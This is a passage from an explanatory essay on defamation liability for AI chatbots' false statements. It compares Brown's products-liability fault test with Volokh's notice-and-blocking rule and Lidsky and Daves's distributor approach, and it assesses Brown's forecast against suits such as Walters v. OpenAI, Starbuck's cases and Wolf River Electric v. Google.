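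They were more demanding than her four examples. Under Georgia law, an alternative design must have been "a marketable reality and technologically feasible" when the company designed the product. The clinic wanted the judge to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false statements about him. Evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes hallucinated shouldn't be enough. Many computer scientists think developers can reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them, so if knowing about the risk were enough, releasing any model like ChatGPT would be negligent.

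This improves on a general complaint that the company took too few precautions. It also has a basis in older defamation law, which compares publishers with the normal practice of their profession, as the clinic would do with AI companies. A company that skipped a precaution most of its competitors had adopted would have trouble defending itself. But this approach could be expensive for plaintiffs, who may need expert witnesses to prove what the industry does, and the accountant could easily spend more on an expert than he lost in fees.

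The clinic added a second test for what happens after release. Agency law can make an employer liable for supervising a worker badly, and the clinic compared this with a company's failure to filter a chatbot's output or cut off abusive users. It also thought a public figure could sometimes prove actual malice. Its examples included a developer who trains a model on posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for false stories about politicians, while knowing what the posts say about particular people, and a company that ignores a credible warning about a false statement its chatbot keeps repeating. Both involve conscious disregard of a specific risk, so they meet the *Sullivan* standard for actual malice.

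The judge later ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that the company had taken reasonable care to reduce hallucinations when designing ChatGPT, according to AEI, the think tank that published Calvert's essay.

### Volokh and notice-and-blocking

The law professor Eugene Volokh also compared chatbot defamation with design defects. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft he posted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggested precautions a court might expect. A chatbot could check that a quotation exists before attributing it to someone, omit quotation marks if it can't, or recheck any answer that accuses a person of misconduct. He noticed that OpenAI's 100-page account of GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm but didn't mention libel, defamation or reputation.

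This is close to Brown's fault test, because Volokh used products liability as an analogy for deciding negligence within a defamation case. He proposed a different rule, notice-and-blocking, for cases where the company knows about the falsehood. Under this rule, described in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a company that learns of a specific false claim should take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeating it. For example, it could keep a table of such claims and check new answers against it. The filter would miss some versions of the claim and block some harmless sentences, but Volokh thought the law should not require it to be perfect.

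Volokh doesn't seem to have based notice-and-blocking on Brown's products liability idea, although Kaminski wrote that he did. He posted both the design-defect analogy and the blocking proposal in spring 2023, before his blog announced the publication of Brown's article. He based the blocking proposal on the defamation rules about knowledge and recklessness, and on the liability of bookshops that keep selling a book after learning that it is libellous. The timing doesn't show that Brown took the analogy from him either. Brown and Volokh wrote for the same symposium, in a journal that Volokh helps to edit, and could have read each other's drafts or had the same idea independently.

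Notice-and-blocking comes too late to save the accountant's business with the shop owner, because he can't report the false conviction until he hears about it. If he sends the company proof and it does nothing, he has a strong claim over the next client who reads the same answer. A public figure could also use this route. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams let a conservative activist's defamation claim proceed, partly because the activist said he had warned Google before the disputed answers appeared.

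Volokh was also more worried than Brown about asking courts to judge chatbot designs. In *Large Libel Models*, the published version of his article, Volokh (2023) warned that judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs were feasible. In an earlier draft, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he considered limiting liability for negligent design to physical injury and property damage, because broader liability might lead companies to stop their chatbots from discussing real people, and smaller companies might be unable to afford insurance. He called it a hard call and did not commit to the limit. Brown expected a clear liability framework to encourage innovation, but that depends on whether companies can tell in advance which precautions are enough.

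### Lidsky and Daves's alternative

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose giving AI companies more protection. They argue that hallucinations are unavoidable and sometimes desirable, so defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human mistakes. A company would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time so victims could prove harm to their reputations. If it did both, courts would treat it as a distributor of information, like a bookshop, rather than as a publisher.

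Lyrissa Lidsky's views may carry extra weight with judges because she is helping to write the American Law Institute's new *Restatement* on defamation and privacy, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025).

Distributors are generally liable only if they know or have reason to know that material is defamatory. So the accountant would probably lose his case over the chatbot's answer to the shop owner, even if the company could have prevented it cheaply. Lidsky and Daves would hold users responsible for negligently spreading hallucinations, so the accountant might be able to sue the shop owner instead if the shop owner had carelessly repeated the story. But the shop owner didn't repeat it and just hired another accountant.

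Brown's fault test is better in this situation because it gives companies a reason to fix a bad design before anyone complains. A warning to users does less for the accountant, who never saw it and couldn't control whether the shop owner took it seriously. Lidsky and Daves's proposal would be cheaper and more predictable for companies, which could comply without arguing over every design decision in court. Their record-keeping rule would be useful under Brown's approach too. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so without a record the accountant might be unable to prove what the chatbot told the shop owner.

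## What has she told the public about AI and the law, and how has it held up?

Brown also comments on media law in the press, mostly to explain recent events. In November 2025, though, she predicted that few if any AI defamation suits would reach trial, and that companies would settle the ones they were in danger of losing. The first part has held so far, but it was a fairly safe prediction. The second has little support yet. As of the last reported ruling, in January 2026, Google was still fighting the suit that Brown thought particularly strong.

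### Social media and deepfakes

In July 2020 Facebook announced that it would put an information label on every post about voting by federal officials and candidates. Brown told the Associated Press that she didn't object to labels as such, but that Facebook had "missed the opportunity to do so in a clear and meaningful way", according to *Facebook's voting labels on candidate posts sow confusion*, a Syracuse University notice (Datz, 2020). She reasoned that people were used to seeing flags only on problem posts. If one candidate gave the correct election date and another falsely claimed that postal votes wouldn't count, both posts would get a label, so readers might distrust the first or ignore the label on the second.

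Brown's criticism has held up well. Before the 2022 midterm elections, Facebook's parent company, Meta, acknowledged that users had found the 2020 labels overused and said it would be more selective. Labelling everything did, however, spare Facebook from deciding which politicians were lying.

Brown told Bloomberg Law in October 2022 that tech companies "now have to worry about the circuit split" over the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation (Mazzer, 2022, *Supreme Court Justices Pressured To Decide*). One federal appeals court had blocked most of Florida's law, and then another, the Fifth Circuit, had upheld the Texas one. Such a split makes the Supreme Court more likely to step in, and it took both cases. Its decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* went fairly well for the companies.

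Brown very probably also wrote *Congress Wants to Solve Deepfakes by 2020*, a mid-2019 essay for *Slate*'s Future Tense. An online copy has no byline, but the essay contains the same criticisms of the same two bills as her 2020 deepfakes article, and a phrase from that article's title, "the weaponization of disinformation".

The essay defends Section 230 more fully than the article does. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, had suggested that platforms might not deserve their immunity if they handled fraudulent content carelessly. The essay responds that Congress granted the immunity partly to encourage platforms to reduce harmful content, since it lets them try moderation methods without being sued over every mistake. Without the immunity, the essay argues, platforms would use automated filters to block large amounts of lawful speech.

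The advice not to rush looks right in hindsight. Congress passed neither bill, and no deepfake made much difference in the 2020 election. When Congress did act, in 2025, it addressed the narrower subject of intimate images.

### The forecast

In a *New York Times* article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Brown said that a verdict holding a company liable for its model's output could bring a huge number of claims from other people who discover falsehoods about themselves. She suspected that a case against a vulnerable company is therefore "going to go away" because the company will settle.

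This reasoning is plausible. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers would learn from it that these cases can be won and roughly what they are worth. They would learn much less from a confidential settlement. An AI company also has more reason than a newspaper to fear copycat lawsuits, because its model answers questions about millions of people.

But settling has a similar risk if it makes a company look willing to pay. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, two months after Meta settled with him.

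There has been no flood of claims so far. At least six AI defamation suits had been filed in the United States by November 2025, and nine by June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Sergii Grybniak filed the last two, against Google and X, alleging that their AI systems overstated what a court had found about his sale of crypto tokens.

### Have any of the suits reached trial?

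No AI defamation suit appeared to have reached a jury when Brown made her forecast, and none is known to have done so since. But only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. Even if AI defamation suits were five times as likely to reach trial, there would still be about a 63% chance that none of nine suits would. Several of the nine are also too recent to have gone to trial.

The suits that have ended or left court did so for different reasons. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won on May 19, 2025 by summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

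Judge Tracie Cason's finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care was only one of the grounds for her ruling. She ruled that a statement isn't defamatory if the person who reads it doesn't believe it, and the journalist admitted that he hadn't trusted ChatGPT's answer and had quickly found it to be false. She also relied on ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice by marketing ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated, but Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

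Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, according to *Defamation in the AI Age* by the law firm Haynes Boone, after Microsoft's AI mixed him up with someone who had a similar name. The case went to private arbitration. When Haynes Boone checked the court's docket, it didn't show whether the arbitration had finished.

Neither case ended the way Brown described, with a company paying to avoid a verdict. *Walters* is still consistent with her view, since OpenAI had a strong defence and used it. Other AI companies could also use the decision. Google later cited it in its defence against Starbuck, although the Delaware judge didn't find it relevant at that stage.

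### Do companies settle when they are vulnerable?

Meta's settlement with Starbuck is the clearest example of what Brown expected. Starbuck is known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. Meta's AI had falsely placed him in the US Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled in August without formally responding to his complaint. It made him an adviser on its AI but wouldn't say whether it was paying him.

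This settlement came three months before the forecast, and the *Times* article mentions it, so it can't count as a success for the forecast. It also doesn't show that Meta was likely to lose, because Starbuck would probably have had to prove actual malice as a public figure, and no judge had yet considered whether he could.

Companies have other reasons to settle. Fuller (2026) points out in *Defamation by AI* that disputes over negligence and actual malice often require expensive discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, so even a successful defence can be costly. Politics may also matter. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Donald Trump's suit over the suspension of his accounts, although courts had generally rejected such claims.

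This makes Brown's second prediction hard to test. If a settlement is what shows that a company was vulnerable, no result could prove her wrong, because any suit that didn't settle would count as weak. A fair test needs a suit that looked strong before anyone knew how it would end, and Brown picked one herself.

### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that an unusual number of customers were cancelling. They had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. The false claims came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Wolf River couldn't correct them with Google's tools, and sued Google in March 2025.

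Brown, Eugene Volokh and several other experts told the *Times* that this case looked particularly strong, partly because Wolf River could document its losses. Its complaint listed $388,000 in cancelled contracts. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

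Wolf River also avoids the problem that defeated Walters, because the cancellations show that its customers believed Google. The only person known to have read ChatGPT's output about Walters didn't believe it. Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it should have to prove only negligence.

Wolf River also seems to have good evidence of carelessness. Google's summaries cited sources for the claim, but Wolf River says none of them contained it. Under Brown's products liability proposal, Wolf River could argue that a better-designed system would have checked the cited pages first. Google's spokesperson José Castañeda said the company "acted quickly to fix" the problem once it knew. But shortly before the *Times* article appeared, a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced a summary saying the attorney general was suing.

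Google does not seem to be in a hurry to settle. It tried to move the case from state court to federal court, which many large companies prefer, partly because they worry about local favouritism. It had 30 days to do this once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. Google received a letter on March 14, 2025, in which Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, but it didn't file to move the case until June 9. In January 2026, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

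This counts only somewhat against Brown's forecast. Wolf River estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, and even the lower figure is more than 280 times the value of the cancelled contracts in its complaint. Google could expect to lose and still refuse to pay anything close to that. Brown also didn't say how soon she expected companies to settle, and many suits settle only when a trial is near and both sides have seen the evidence.

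### Google's other cases

Starbuck is suing Google for $15 million over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted several women and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the statements appeared. Castañeda said that most of Starbuck's claims dated from 2023 and that Google had dealt with them at the time.

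Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026. A month earlier, *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a note by the law firm Benesch, had described the first AI defamation suits as struggling, so her ruling was an important change for plaintiffs. But it shows only a little about how vulnerable Google is. At this stage, Adams had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, and Delaware law required her to decide only whether he could possibly win.

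Adams even accepted, for the time being, two claims that Google's AI had apparently generated about itself: that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. These claims are poor evidence, since a chatbot can make up a user count as easily as a criminal conviction. Adams left room to reconsider them after discovery. She also left Google's warnings to users for later, because she didn't yet know which warnings those users had seen.

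Her ruling that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement will probably last longer. Cason read Georgia law as requiring that proof, which let OpenAI win by showing that a reader was sceptical, but Google can't win just by doing the same.

Judge Thomas Durkin also let part of James Keene's Illinois suit against Google proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene, a former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that Google apologised to him privately in 2025 but was still publishing false claims about him in September 2026. Keene has to prove actual malice, so his case is harder than Wolf River's, but an apology would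 be useful evidence that Google knew about the errors.

Google was still defending all three suits at last report. It has taken the same approach in Germany, where it said in June 2026 that it would appeal a ruling that held it liable for false AI Overviews (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). This suggests that Google is more willing than Meta to risk an unfavourable ruling. With so few cases, that difference could explain who settles just as well as vulnerability does. The German case isn't a counterexample to what Brown said, because she was talking about American suits, and German courts usually award much smaller damages.

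The best support for Brown's reasoning is *Garcia*, which is not a defamation case. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it after the judge refused to dismiss it. Starbuck's case against Google has now reached a similar point. In discovery, he can ask what Google's staff did with his two letters, and Google will have a good reason to settle if the staff did nothing.
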